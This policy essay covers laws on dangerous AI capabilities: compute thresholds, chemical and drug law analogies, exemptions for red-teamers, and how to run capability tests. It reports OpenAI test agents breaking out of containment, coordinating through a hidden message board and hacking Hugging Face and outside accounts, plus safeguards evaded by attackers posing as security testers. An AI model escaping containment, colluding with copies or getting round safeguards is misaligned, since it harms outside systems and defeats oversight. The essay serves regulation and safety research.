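Stelling and colleagues recommend pairing a measurable sign of risk with a measurable standard for safeguards, so that reaching the first triggers the second. An entry on a legal list could use the same kind of risk measure. For example, it could cover any model with which at least 5 of 20 science graduates complete a harmless laboratory task that stands in for making a weapon, when no more than 1 of 20 completes it without the model. A developer could check this before release. But the entry would miss a model that is no help with the chosen task but very helpful with a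 different route to the same weapon.

### Computing limits in the EU and California

Regulators cannot test every model for weapons capabilities, so legislators use training compute to decide which developers must assess their own. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares the main thresholds. The EU AI Act puts its heaviest duties for general-purpose models on those trained with at least 10^25 operations, whose developers must evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. California's SB 53 uses 10^26, ten times as much, and its fullest duties apply only if the developer also has annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act uses the same two thresholds. Exceeding these thresholds triggers duties but does not make a model illegal.

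The EU's compute threshold is somewhat flexible. Under Article 51 of the Act, the legal test is whether a model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. Training above 10^25 operations creates a presumption that it does, but the developer may try to rebut this, and the Commission can also designate models trained with less compute. California's legislators considered a weaker provision for SB 53 but dropped it. It would have let the attorney general report on dangerous smaller developers, but covering them would have required a new law.

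The choice of threshold greatly affects how many models are covered. As of May 2026, according to CSIS, the research group Epoch AI estimated that three models had passed 10^26 (xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5) and about fifteen more lay between 10^25 and 10^26. The European threshold of 10^25 therefore covered roughly eighteen of the models Epoch tracked, while the Californian threshold of 10^26 covered three.

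In December 2026 Anthropic published internal training data that provide a better test of California's threshold of 10^26 operations. The data appeared in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), a reply to OpenAI. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that set new performance records (Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, 2026). Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, attributes this to better algorithms. According to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, he thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 operations in a single training run, even if it did nothing to slow its own research (*Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026).

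This is a serious problem for SB 53, which defines a frontier model by the 10^26 figure. Anthropic clearly expected the law to apply to it, since it published *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) shortly before the law took effect, but a record-setting model below that figure is not a "frontier model" in California.

The word "most" allows for exceptions, however. In a discussion on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Vladimir Nesov pointed out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more than 10^26 operations without contradicting the statement. If they did, the limit still covers the models with the strongest hacking and biology skills, at least for now. Nesov had earlier guessed that the smaller Claude Opus 4 models took about 3 x 10^26 operations, but lowered his estimate after Anthropic's statement. Developers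 can easily measure compute, but outsiders' estimates may be wrong by enough to put a model on the wrong side of the limit, so a regulator needs the developer's records.

Ranking models by compute can also put a weaker model above a stronger one. Developers increasingly improve a finished base model through reinforcement learning, in which software rewards the model for good answers and adjusts its weights. OpenAI's o3, which relied heavily on this, scored 149 on Anthropic's index of general capability, compared with 137 for GPT-4.5. But GPT-4.5 was on Epoch's list of models above 10^26 operations and o3 was not, so a regulator using that list would have tested GPT-4.5 but not the more capable o3.

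OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested that developers agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. They would not pass a limit until they could monitor their models well enough. Unlike compute, loss reflects better algorithms, but Kaplan objects that it also misses improvements made after pretraining. GPT-4.5 had a lower, and so better, loss than o3, so loss misranks the two models, as compute does. He adds that a developer could make its loss look worse with almost no harm to its business, for example by changing the last stage of pretraining, because customers never see the figure. To look worse on a test of the finished model's abilities, it would have to sell a worse product or lie. Kaplan's company competes with OpenAI, and the two firms measure loss on different data, but the o3 comparison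 uses OpenAI's own models and is hard to dismiss.

### How quickly a fixed limit goes out of date

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines software progress as a reduction in the compute needed to reach the same capability. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) that the compute needed falls about sixfold a year.

Suppose that a model today needs 10^26 operations to learn to break into well-defended computers without help, and that a legislature therefore sets its limit there. If the requirement falls sixfold a year, then after *t* years it is 10^26 divided by 6^*t*. After one year, a developer can train a model with the same hacking ability using about 1.7 x 10^25 operations. After two years, it needs about 2.8 x 10^24, which is below even the EU's threshold. A model trained right up to the unchanged limit after two years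 would be as capable as one that needed 3.6 x 10^27 operations at the start.

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, gives other estimates of the yearly fall, ranging from threefold to sixtyfold. If sustained for two years, these rates would produce a total fall of between ninefold and 3,600-fold.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Needed after one year | Needed after two years | Time until 10^25 is enough |
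|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 3.3 x 10^25 | 1.1 x 10^25 | About 25 months |
| Sixfold | 1.7 x 10^25 | 2.8 x 10^24 | About 15 months |
| Sixtyfold | 1.7 x 10^24 | 2.8 x 10^22 | About 7 months |

The highest figure, from *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, is probably too high for this purpose. A commenter there objected that it depends on models such as Grok 3, whose developers seem to have used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Later developers can match such a model with much less compute even if the field as a whole has not improved sixtyfold. Using any single figure is also a problem because, as Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* explains, a new method might halve the compute needed in a small training run and cut it a thousandfold in a very large one. The savings a regulator observes in small academic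 experiments may therefore be a poor guide to the savings in the models it worries about.

Even at the slowest rate in the table, the compute needed for a given capability falls by almost 90% in two years, which is less time than many bills take to become law. According to CSIS, American states took the 10^26 figure from President Biden's 2023 executive order. If compute requirements had fallen sixfold a year for the three years since, a capability that needed 10^26 operations then would need about 5 x 10^23 now.

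Regulators can keep lowering the compute threshold as algorithms improve, but each cut also brings in more harmless models, and eventually the universities and small companies that train them. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposes starting at 10^25 operations and having a government agency review the criteria at least once a year. The EU Act lets the Commission change its threshold without new legislation, and names algorithmic improvements as a reason to do so. Barnett considers the point at which a single consumer graphics card is enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model and limits on compute no longer work. He would therefore also restrict some research into better algorithms, which is far more intrusive than a compute threshold.

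Whether the computing threshold should fall depends on what the regulator is worried about. If it wants to watch the most advanced models because nobody understands them yet, the threshold should rise as developers build bigger models. If it wants to prevent a particular ability, such as designing a nerve agent, the threshold should fall, since the agent is just as deadly when designed by a model trained with less computing power. A prohibited list covers particular abilities, so its computing limits will always need lowering.

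### Money as a proxy

Revenue thresholds don't go out of date in the same way as computing limits, and tax authorities already know how to check revenue. Revenue is a reasonable guide to which companies can afford lawyers and testers, but a poor guide to which are dangerous. A well-funded laboratory with no revenue may build a model that nobody else can match, and a revenue test like California's would exempt it from the fullest duties. Anthropic's proposal addresses this by covering developers that train models using more than 10^25 operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

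Some bills have used the cost of training instead. SB 1047, the Californian bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and at least $100 million of computing. Newsom objected that a law focused on the most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. A Michigan bill sets the threshold at $5 million per model, but applies only to developers whose models from the past year cost more than $100 million in total. CSIS thinks the drafters had in mind DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that reportedly cost only about $6 million to train but was trained after hundreds of experiments.

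The second figure in the Michigan bill, a yearly total, looks more durable than a limit on one training run. Kaplan still regards compute as perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because developers use so much of it on experiments and generating training data. A developer that keeps its final run under 10^26 operations would find it harder to hide the year of work that made the small run possible. A yearly total would still miss anyone who copies the finished methods or fine-tunes someone else's open-weight model for a few hundred dollars.

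### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which has banned these weapons since 1997, combines a list with a catch-all clause. Its three schedules name toxic chemicals and their ingredients. Schedule 1 contains substances with little or no peaceful use, such as sarin, and a country may hold no more than one tonne of them in total, for purposes such as medical research. Schedule 3 contains substances that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene, which is used to make plastics. Factories must declare production above set quantities, and inspectors can visit them.

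The treaty defines chemical weapons in Article II, and its annex on chemicals states that the schedules are not a definition. The Article II definition covers all toxic chemicals and their precursors, listed or not, unless they are intended for purposes the treaty permits, "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion. It makes chlorine, which is on no schedule, legal at a waterworks but illegal in a bomb. The treaty's investigators concluded in 2023 that there were reasonable grounds to believe the Syrian air force had dropped chlorine on the town of Douma. The criterion also covered the Novichok nerve agents used in Salisbury in 2018, two years before the treaty's members added them to Schedule 1.

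The treaty thus covers poisons that nobody has invented yet, but its scope is somewhat less certain. A plant manager can look up phosgene in a schedule, but whether a drum of chlorine is a weapon depends on its intended use. The reference to types and quantities helps because investigators can compare the physical stock with its stated purpose. For example, a small pool-supply shop with 50 tonnes of chlorine would need to explain why it had so much.

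Routine inspection covers less than the ban does. It concentrates on scheduled chemicals, and for the rest the treaty uses a proxy much like a computing limit. A site must declare itself if it makes more than 200 tonnes a year of unlisted organic chemicals, or more than 30 tonnes of one containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine, elements common in nerve agents. The Convention therefore combines a list of known dangers, production thresholds that inspectors use to decide where else to look, and a purpose test for everything else. An AI law could combine the same three tools, even if it can't copy their contents.

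### Drug analogues

Drug schedules list particular molecules, and chemists learned that changing a few atoms could produce an unlisted drug with a similar effect. Congress responded with the Controlled Substance Analogue Enforcement Act of 1986. Under the Act, a substance is an analogue if its chemical structure is "substantially similar" to that of a drug in the two strictest schedules and it has, or the seller presents it as having, a similar or greater effect on the nervous system. The law treats an analogue intended for human consumption as a Schedule I drug.

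Prosecutors could now bring charges over a new drug from its first day of sale, without waiting for an agency to list it, but they lost a clear line between legal and illegal drugs. Chemists have no agreed measure of "substantially similar", and in *United States v. Forbes* (1992) a federal court in Colorado held the law too vague to apply to a stimulant called AET, after experts had disagreed about its structure. Sellers also began labelling their powders as bath salts, "not for human consumption". In *McFadden v. United States* (2015), a case against such a seller, the Supreme Court required prosecutors to prove that the defendant knew the substance was controlled, or knew the features that made it an analogue. This requirement protects people who made an honest mistake, but it makes convictions harder.

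Britain's Psychoactive Substances Act 2016 dropped the comparison with listed drugs. It covers anything "capable of producing a psychoactive effect in a person who consumes it", then exempts alcohol, nicotine, caffeine, medicines and food. This is about as close as drug law comes to a pure capability rule, and it is so broad that without the exemptions it would have outlawed the supply of coffee.

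### Where the comparison with software fails

An analogue clause for AI might cover any model "substantially similar" to a listed one in structure and effect. Structural similarity is a useful test in chemistry because similar molecules often act on the body in similar ways and a laboratory can identify a molecule exactly. It is a much weaker guide to what a language model can do. Most large models share the same basic design, so a structural test would either cover nearly all of them or depend on details that have little to do with danger. Two models can also have almost identical weights but differ greatly in the help they give, for example if one has been fine-tuned for a few hours on virology papers. For AI, a structural test is useful mainly for showing that someone has copied a listed model and altered it slightly.

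The remaining criterion is effect, and testing a model's effect means measuring its capability. The catch-all clause would still be worth having, since it could cover a new model that performs as well as a listed one on the same tests, whatever its size or training cost. Even with the clause, the regulator would have to choose the tests and a passing score.

The Convention's test of types and quantities fails for a different reason. Fifty tonnes of chlorine take up space and need a supplier, while a model's weights fit on a disk and cost almost nothing to copy. The same copy can serve both a hospital and a poisoner, so purpose can't be inferred from the number of copies. The nearest equivalent to quantity is the computing power available to run the model, which limits how many AI agents an attacker can put to work. Computing power matters much less if the harm comes from a single good answer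 about a toxin.

Purpose is also harder to prove. Someone stockpiling a nerve agent's ingredients has few innocent explanations, but a question about how a virus spreads could come from any medical school. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, Anthropic warns that sophisticated attackers disguise dangerous tasks as ordinary research. Because the company couldn't reliably tell the two apart, it launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked.

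For a developer that wants only to sell subscriptions, a catch-all clause based on knowledge would work better than one based on purpose. The clause could apply once the developer knows, from its own tests or a credible outside report, that an unlisted model gives as much help with a weapon as a listed one. Only a developer that continued after learning this would commit an offence, so honest mistakes would be protected, as they are under *McFadden*. The law would also have to require the tests and use the computing and spending figures to determine which developers must run them.

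## Exemptions for red-teamers and safety researchers

The most direct way to test whether an image generator can produce child sexual abuse images is to prompt it for one. In the UK, a tester who succeeds has probably committed a crime, because the law forbids making such an image by any method and allows very few defences. Other entries on a prohibited list would create the same problem. For example, a ban on possessing any model that can design a nerve agent would also apply to a red-teamer with a copy.

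Lord Hanson, a Home Office minister, told the House of Lords that AI developers and safety organisations faced "significant legal jeopardy" if they tested whether models could generate child sexual abuse images, according to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025). Most companies therefore used tests that the UK AI Security Institute's *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material* describes as "indirect and imperfect". A tester might, for example, check separately whether a model can draw children and whether it can draw naked adults. A model that can do both can probably combine them, but the tester doesn't know whether its safeguards would stop an offender from doing so. According to the UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025), developers could not identify when their safeguards failed or verify that a fix had worked.

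### The UK's technology testing defence

The *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which contains the UK's image-generator offence, also allows ministers to create a "technology testing defence". An early draft covered only investigations of child abuse image-generators. In November 2025 the government proposed a wider version that includes extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent. Lord Hanson wrote in a letter to another peer that this version also covers other child abuse material, such as advice on grooming.

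Ministers must first make regulations, approved by both Houses of Parliament, that create a defence for authorised testers. A Secretary of State can then authorise particular testers, who could use the defence if prosecuted for a listed offence. Parliament does not vote on individual authorisations, which the UK government regards as "essentially a contractual or regulatory process". The government argues that waiting for Parliament to approve each new tester could leave gaps in testing.

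The Act does not limit who can be a tester. The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025) gives AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation as examples, and officials in the Home Office or another department could also qualify. AISI expects the government to authorise "a small number of organisations". The Act's wording would allow a university to be one of them, though the government's examples include none.

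Authorised testers may work for either of two purposes. They may investigate whether somebody made or adapted a technology to produce prohibited material, for example when a charity finds a model on an offenders' forum. They may also test whether a technology could be used to produce it, for example when an ordinary image generator is about to go on sale. The defence extends to activities "in connection with" testing, which presumably include storing the results and showing them to a colleague.

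Section 112 lists the offences the testing defence can cover, including making, sharing and possessing indecent images of children, and possessing a model built to generate them. The list omits a separate offence in the same Act, in force since 29 June 2026, of making or supplying a tool for creating fake intimate images of adults. If an authorised tester fine-tunes a general model to see how easily it becomes a nudification app, the testing defence could cover the images it produces but not the altered model. For the model, the tester would need one of the offence's own defences, such as having taken "all reasonable steps" to prevent the tool's use without consent. Ministers can add offences to the list by regulation, and they should correct what looks like an oversight.

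The Act leaves any conditions on how testers work to ministers, who can also suspend or withdraw an authorisation, charge fees to recover their costs, and create offences, punishable only by a fine, for breaking the rules. Testers who went well outside their authorisation would presumably also lose their defence to the offence of possessing an image-generator, which carries a maximum sentence of five years. The UK government promised to bring together experts in AI and child safety to help design the conditions, which are meant to protect sensitive data, prevent leaks and support the researchers who look at the results.

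Both sections came into force on 29 June 2026, but the government does not appear to have made any regulations under them. If it hasn't, nobody can use the defence yet and direct testing is as risky as before. If ministers bring the image-generator offence into force before the regulations are ready, a charity that keeps an offender's model to study it will have to rely on the offence's other defences.

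The scheme permits testing but does not require it. Rani Govender of the NSPCC, a children's charity, welcomed the change but thought testing should be mandatory, according to Digital Watch's *UK moves to curb AI-generated child abuse imagery with pre-release testing*. She has a point, since the developers most likely to volunteer are those that already take the problem seriously. A British authorisation also gives no protection under American law to a developer that tests in California.

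### Research exclusions in EU law

A European researcher has to satisfy both the AI Act and national criminal law. The AI Act does not apply to systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. It also exempts research and testing before release, but not testing in real-world conditions.

Outside researchers mostly test products that are already on sale, which neither exclusion clearly covers. A company that sells an image generator did not build it solely for research, and the exclusion for pre-release testing ended at release. A university researcher who gets this generator to produce an abuse image is using it professionally to make banned material, which Article 5 forbids. The remaining protection is the exception for countries whose law allows a "without right" defence.

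The EU's 2011 directive on child sexual abuse requires member states to punish people who intentionally produce or possess abuse images "without right". Its recitals let member states recognise a defence for material with a medical, scientific or similar purpose, and also mention hotlines that take reports from the public. Because the scientific defence is optional, the same experiment could be lawful in one member state and criminal in another.

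Under the AI Act's exclusions, a developer that obtains an abuse image from an unreleased model is safe from the AI regulator, but it still needs a defence under national criminal law. Testing for adult nudity is much easier, because a researcher can use photographs of colleagues who have given explicit consent. But some tests can't use volunteers, such as checking whether a filter recognises and protects the faces of celebrities.

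### Researchers outside the companies

Most outside red-teamers look for jailbreaks, biased answers or copied artwork, not illegal images. They usually risk losing an account or being sued for breaking a company's terms of service. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) reviewed the policies of seven AI companies and found that the terms for popular systems prohibited much of this work. The companies could close a researcher's account, often without giving reasons or hearing an appeal.

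"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research, with Midjourney suspending the most. Reid Southen, an artist and co-author of the paper, had helped to show that Midjourney's image generator reproduced copyrighted material. Midjourney repeatedly suspended the account used for this work, without warning or explanation. It gave no refunds, so the suspensions soon cost hundreds of dollars, and it blocked credit cards and email addresses, which made it harder to open new accounts.

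The suspensions also affect what people study. According to Longpre and colleagues, much of the research used Meta's Llama models, because anyone can download the weights and attack the model without an account that could be suspended. Some researchers may also have chosen milder subjects over the most dangerous ones. The evidence for this is thin, since it comes from informal conversations among people already doing such research, and the paper keeps most of the suspension cases anonymous. But these conversations would also miss anyone the rules had deterred completely, so the problem could be larger than the paper suggests.

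The paper proposed two voluntary promises. In one, a legal safe harbour, a company would agree not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow its published rules for reporting flaws. Researchers would have to stay within the systems covered, report flaws promptly, avoid harming users, and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. Some companies already promised this to people looking for traditional security flaws, such as ways into other users' accounts, but the promise did not cover jailbreaks. Meta and Anthropic also reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide who was acting in good faith. Longpre and colleagues were right to want this discretion removed, because a company embarrassed by a finding is poorly placed to judge the researcher's good faith.

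Under a technical safe harbour, the company would also promise not to suspend researchers for such work. This is harder to run because a researcher's attempts to get bomb-making instructions look the same as those of someone planning a bombing. A university or other trusted body could approve researchers in advance, give them traceable access keys and take responsibility for any misuse. The University of Michigan played a similar role for researchers using Meta's social media data. Alternatively, companies could keep suspending accounts as they do now but restore those of genuine researchers through an independent appeals process with published criteria.

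A company can promise not to sue researchers, but it cannot exempt them from criminal law. Longpre and colleagues therefore asked governments to give clear guidance and, where appropriate, legal protection for testing that produces illegal content. Their model was a 2022 US Department of Justice policy that "good-faith security research should not be charged" under the main American hacking law. A government can introduce such a policy quickly, but a later administration can withdraw it just as quickly, and it doesn't prevent private lawsuits.

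### The copyright petition and later protections

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a 1998 US law, forbids bypassing the technical locks that control access to copyrighted works. A company could argue that jailbreaking an AI model does this. The US Copyright Office considers temporary exemptions every three years. Security researchers already had one when a petitioner asked in 2023 for another to let researchers investigate bias in generative AI.

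The Justice Department's computer crime section supported the proposed exemption and suggested that it cover other harmful outputs as well. But in October 2024 the Copyright Office recommended against it, and the Librarian of Congress, who makes the final decision, did not grant it. The office accepted that the research was valuable but found that researchers' difficulties came mainly from terms of service and account suspensions, which an exemption from section 1201 would not remove. This fairly reflects the evidence Longpre and colleagues had gathered, and it makes the technical safe harbour look more useful than the copyright exemption. The next set of exemptions is due in 2027.

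The threat of legal action against researchers was real. When the *New York Times* sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI argued that the newspaper had "hacked" ChatGPT to produce its evidence. A researcher without the newspaper's legal resources might well give up when faced with such an accusation.

Companies have since granted some protection. OpenAI extended its safe harbour to academic research on model safety after reading a draft of the Longpre paper, although the exact scope of the protection remained unclear. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs flaw-reporting programmes for other companies, published standard wording for a safe harbour covering AI research, which each company can choose whether to adopt.

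The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, contains a broader commitment. Developers can use this voluntary code to show that they comply with the AI Act, and its safety chapter applies to the most advanced models. Developers that sign the chapter agree to give some independent evaluators free access, and not to retaliate against them legally or technically for their tests or findings. Evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse personal data or endanger the public. The code combines the two safe harbours, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all signed it. But it protects only the evaluators a company accepts, so it doesn't cover an artist who finds something embarrassing to the company through an ordinary account.

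Legal protection is also of little use to a tester who cannot get access to the model. Muncaster (2026), in *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, reports that the Trump administration for a time prevented testing bodies outside the US from using leading American models. Even AISI, a government body with ample legal backing, had its tests interrupted, though it had resumed them by October.

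### Whom to exempt, and when

A law can exempt a person, an institution or an activity. Exempting named people makes it easy to check backgrounds and assign blame, but it doesn't protect an unnamed doctoral student who runs the same test. Institutions have secure premises and a reputation to lose, and exempting them covers new staff without a fresh application each time, but it excludes independent researchers such as Southen. Exempting an activity protects anyone who does a defined kind of test in a defined way, so it is the most open approach and the hardest to police.

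The UK image-generator offence already mixes these approaches. Its defences for the intelligence agencies and Ofcom depend on who a person works for, though Ofcom's also covers people who assist its online safety work. Anyone else has a defence if they can prove that they acted to prevent, detect or investigate crime. A safety researcher could plausibly use this last defence for holding an offender's model, but it applies only to charges about the image-generator, so the researcher would need a separate defence for any new images they made.

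A legislator must also choose between a licence that researchers obtain beforehand and a defence that they raise afterwards. With a licence, the regulator can inspect the laboratory before anything dangerous happens, and the researchers know in advance that their work is legal. But they have to wait for approval, and a government that dislikes a line of research can refuse it. With a defence, work can start at once, but the police may seize the researchers' computers long before a court hears their explanation. Under the UK offence, the accused also has to prove the purpose.

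The better choice depends on what the test produces. An abuse image or a working weapon design is dangerous as soon as it exists, which justifies making researchers apply first. Most jailbreaks produce nothing worse than text that breaks a company's rules, so requiring a licence for them would be unreasonable. For cases in between, such as testing whether a model can write exploits for old software, researchers could register a plan and begin after 20 working days unless the regulator objected. This would leave a dated record of what they intended, which could count for or against them if their work were later questioned.

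Anyone the regulator refuses should be able to appeal to somebody else. Section 111 of the UK Act does not mention appeals, although section 110, on age checks in pornography, allows ministers to provide for them. Ministers could probably include an appeal in the testing regulations anyway. Without one, a refused applicant could seek judicial review, but a small charity is unlikely to pay for it, and the court would usually consider only whether the decision was lawful, not whether it was right.

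### Rules that are too tight or too loose

Britain's rules were too tight before the testing defence. The law against abuse images predates image generators by decades, and Parliament did not intend it to stop developers from checking their safeguards. In effect, though, an offender at home could learn more about a model's weaknesses than the company that sold it. The planned scheme could repeat this mistake in a milder form if it authorises only a handful of organisations. A developer has a commercial reason not to test its own product too thoroughly, and one or two charities cannot examine every model on the market.

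Loose exemptions fail because it is easy to claim to be a researcher. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers, who it believed worked for the Chinese state, had used its Claude model in attacks on about thirty organisations. They got past Claude's safeguards partly by pretending to work for a security firm carrying out defensive tests. A law that unconditionally exempted "security research" would give such people the same excuse in court, or at least make them harder to prosecute.

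Even a licence can be too loose if an interested party issues it. The whaling convention of 1946 allows each government to grant its own permits to kill whales for science, and governments could still do so after commercial whaling was banned. Japan killed about 3,600 minke whales under its second Antarctic research programme from 2005 onwards. In 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled that the permits were not for scientific research. The judges considered whether the programme's design made sense for its stated aims, rather than what Japanese officials privately wanted, and found unexplained sample sizes and very few published results.

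An AI regulator could apply the same test. A team that claims to be measuring whether a model helps novices make a toxin should be able to explain why it needs 40 participants, what it will compare them with and what result would change its mind. Someone who only wants the recipe will find these questions hard to answer. Developers should also not have the final say on which of their projects count as exempt testing, for the same reason that Japan should not have judged its own whaling.

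### Containment duties and the Hugging Face incident

*How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) explains that the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face, in an incident disclosed in July 2026, were taking a test of how well they could exploit vulnerable software. They broke out by attacking the infrastructure around the test. No law prohibited the capability, so OpenAI needed no exemption. If a law did ban hacking ability, an exemption would have to allow this kind of test.

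According to *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026), around 1,200 agents in separate test environments had worked together through a shared message board, and about 700 joined the attack. An internal team at OpenAI had noticed an agent using a message board in late May, weeks before the company disclosed the break-in. The agents also got into accounts on other services. OpenAI confirmed four accounts across four services and promised to notify the owners (Fortune, 2026). Hugging Face had already gone to the police without knowing who the attacker was.

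An exemption for this kind of testing should therefore require the tester to assume that the model will attack whatever surrounds it. An image generator acts only when someone asks it for a picture, so a locked room and a disconnected computer are almost enough to contain it. A hacking agent needs a closed network with no route to the internet, no working passwords for outside services, and no hidden way to communicate with its other copies. These duties should depend on the experiment, not the size of the laboratory. OpenAI had far more money and staff than any university department, but a department running one agent on an isolated machine would have been safer.

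Records of what an agent does are useful only if someone reads them and has the authority to stop the test. The late-May observation shows how this can go wrong. The exemption could require testers to pause when an agent does something outside its task, find out how it did so, and tell the regulator before resuming. This would interrupt some harmless experiments, because agents often do odd things. The regulator could limit these interruptions by listing the events that require a pause, such as contact with an outside computer or an unexpected exchange between separate copies of the agent.

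The tester should tell the owner of an affected system immediately. The 90 days of confidentiality that Longpre and colleagues describe are reasonable for an unrepaired software flaw, since early publication would help attackers, but nobody should have to wait that long to learn that their system was broken into. Muncaster reports that Britain plans to amend its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to cover reporting of serious incidents and near misses. The message board discovered in May would arguably have counted as a near miss. Carla Baker of the security company Palo Alto Networks warned that reporting rules will achieve little unless companies monitor agents as they run. She pointed to an OpenAI agent's intrusion into Australia's Medicare portal, which took months to detect and disclose.

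Testers should also destroy dangerous results but keep a record of what they did. A team testing for abuse images can delete each picture once it has recorded the request, the outcome and a hash, a short code computed from the file that identifies it without showing it. Testers should also delete altered models when the project ends. If something has escaped, the logs and the model may be the only way to find out why, so the duty to delete should pause until investigators have finished.

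Meeting these duties should not give a laboratory permission to harm outsiders. The exemption should cover having a hacking model and using it on computers whose owners have agreed. If the model breaks into any other system, ordinary law should apply, and the laboratory's precautions should count for or against it.

### One university team under each design

Suppose four researchers at a British university want to study a small add-on file that offenders are sharing. They plan to test whether the file makes a popular open-weight image model produce child abuse images in response to 500 requests, and whether the filter on a hosted generator blocks the same requests. They will record the results, keep hashes of the images and delete the images themselves.

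| Design | When they can start | Protection from prosecution | Protection from losing the hosted account |
|---|---|---|---|
| No exemption | Indirect tests only | None for direct tests | None |
| Exemption for a named person | After a background check | The named researcher only | None |
| Licence for an institution, as the UK plans | After the university is approved | The whole team, within its conditions | None |
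| Crime-prevention defence, as in the UK offence | At once, at their own risk | Possibly for the altered model, but not for the images | None |
| EU rules | Depends on the country | Only if national law accepts a scientific purpose | None under the bans themselves |
| Company safe harbour | Once the company has agreed to it | None | Yes, if the promise covers the test |

With no exemption, the university's lawyers would almost certainly stop the project, and the team would have to infer the answer from legal pictures. A personal exemption would let the professor run all 1,000 requests, but the other three team members could not help without legal risk, and the work would end if the professor took a job elsewhere.

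The UK licence suits the experiment best. The list of offences covers both the images and adding the file that adapts a model to produce them. The university would have to provide a secure room, check its staff and perhaps pay a fee that a large AI company would hardly notice. If the government refused, the team might have no practical way to challenge the decision.

It would be reckless for the team to rely on the crime-prevention defence, because it does not cover the pictures the experiment is designed to produce. This is so even though relying on it would save months, and a registered plan with complete logs would help prove the team's purpose. If the team moved to an EU country, the AI Act's exclusion for testing before release would not cover a generator already on sale, and its members would need advice on national criminal law before they sent the first prompt.

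Even a licensed team could run only the half of its experiment that uses the open-weight model on the university's own computer. The company behind the hosted generator would see a stream of requests for child abuse images and close the account, probably within minutes. It would be right to do so unless it knew who was asking. The team therefore needs a technical safe harbour as well as a licence, with the government confirming the team's identity to the company before the test begins. Section 111 lets ministers create defences for testers but does not let them make a company keep an account open, so for now the safe harbour would depend on the company's agreement.

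## Testing a model for a prohibited capability

Testers with legal protection and access to a model still have to produce evidence about compliance that a regulator can act on. They do this through a capability evaluation, which tests what a model can do at its best and has four steps. First, the testers choose a task that stands in for the harm, since they can't have the model break into a real hospital's computer systems. Next, they elicit the model's best performance by giving it clear instructions, suitable tools, plenty of time and sometimes extra training. They then compare the result with a baseline, usually what people manage without the model. Finally, somebody decides whether the model is over the threshold.

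Choices made at every step of the test can change the result. A developer that wanted to pass could pick a task harder than the real crime, stop each run after ten minutes, or compare the model with experts when the law is about novices. If a statute names a capability but leaves these choices to the developer, the developer in effect sets the threshold.

Some thresholds need no baseline because a tester can check them by watching the model work alone. OpenAI, for example, rates a model "Critical" for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a goal. Anthropic's CB-1 level instead depends on how much a model helps someone with a basic science degree. To measure that directly, a tester has to recruit such people, give half of them the model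 and see whether they do better than the other half.

### Safeguards on or off

The same model can look harmless or dangerous depending on whether testers leave its safeguards on. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) gives figures from OpenAI's programme for security firms. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model, responded to 1.5% of requests for advanced hacking work, such as getting round a login. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a less restricted model for approved defenders, responded to 95%. Defenders could also use GPT-5.6 Sol without OpenAI's usual filters, and this version responded to only 2%. Nearly all the refusals must have come from the model's own training, so a tester who only switched off the filters would have learned almost nothing about the model's hacking ability.

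A model with better safeguards can be more dangerous than another model once the safeguards are removed. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Astra is much better at hacking when both models' safeguards are off. Which model worries a regulator more would therefore depend on whether the test was run with safeguards on or off.

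The wording of each law determines which test matters. Under the EU's ban on nudification apps, a provider is responsible for the system it supplies, so the tester should leave the safeguards on and send requests a user might send. Because the ban covers outputs that need no "significant technical modification", the tester should also try easy alterations, such as loading a ready-made add-on file.

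The Sanders-Casar definition calls for the opposite test because it covers a system that "can easily be modified to exhibit" the forbidden abilities. A tester would have to remove the refusals, try some fine-tuning and measure the result. In the UK, guilt under section 72 depends on the purpose for which somebody made the model, and a test provides only circumstantial evidence of that. If a model produces abuse images in response to vague requests, somebody probably trained it to, but if it does so once in a thousand attempts, its maker may well be innocent.

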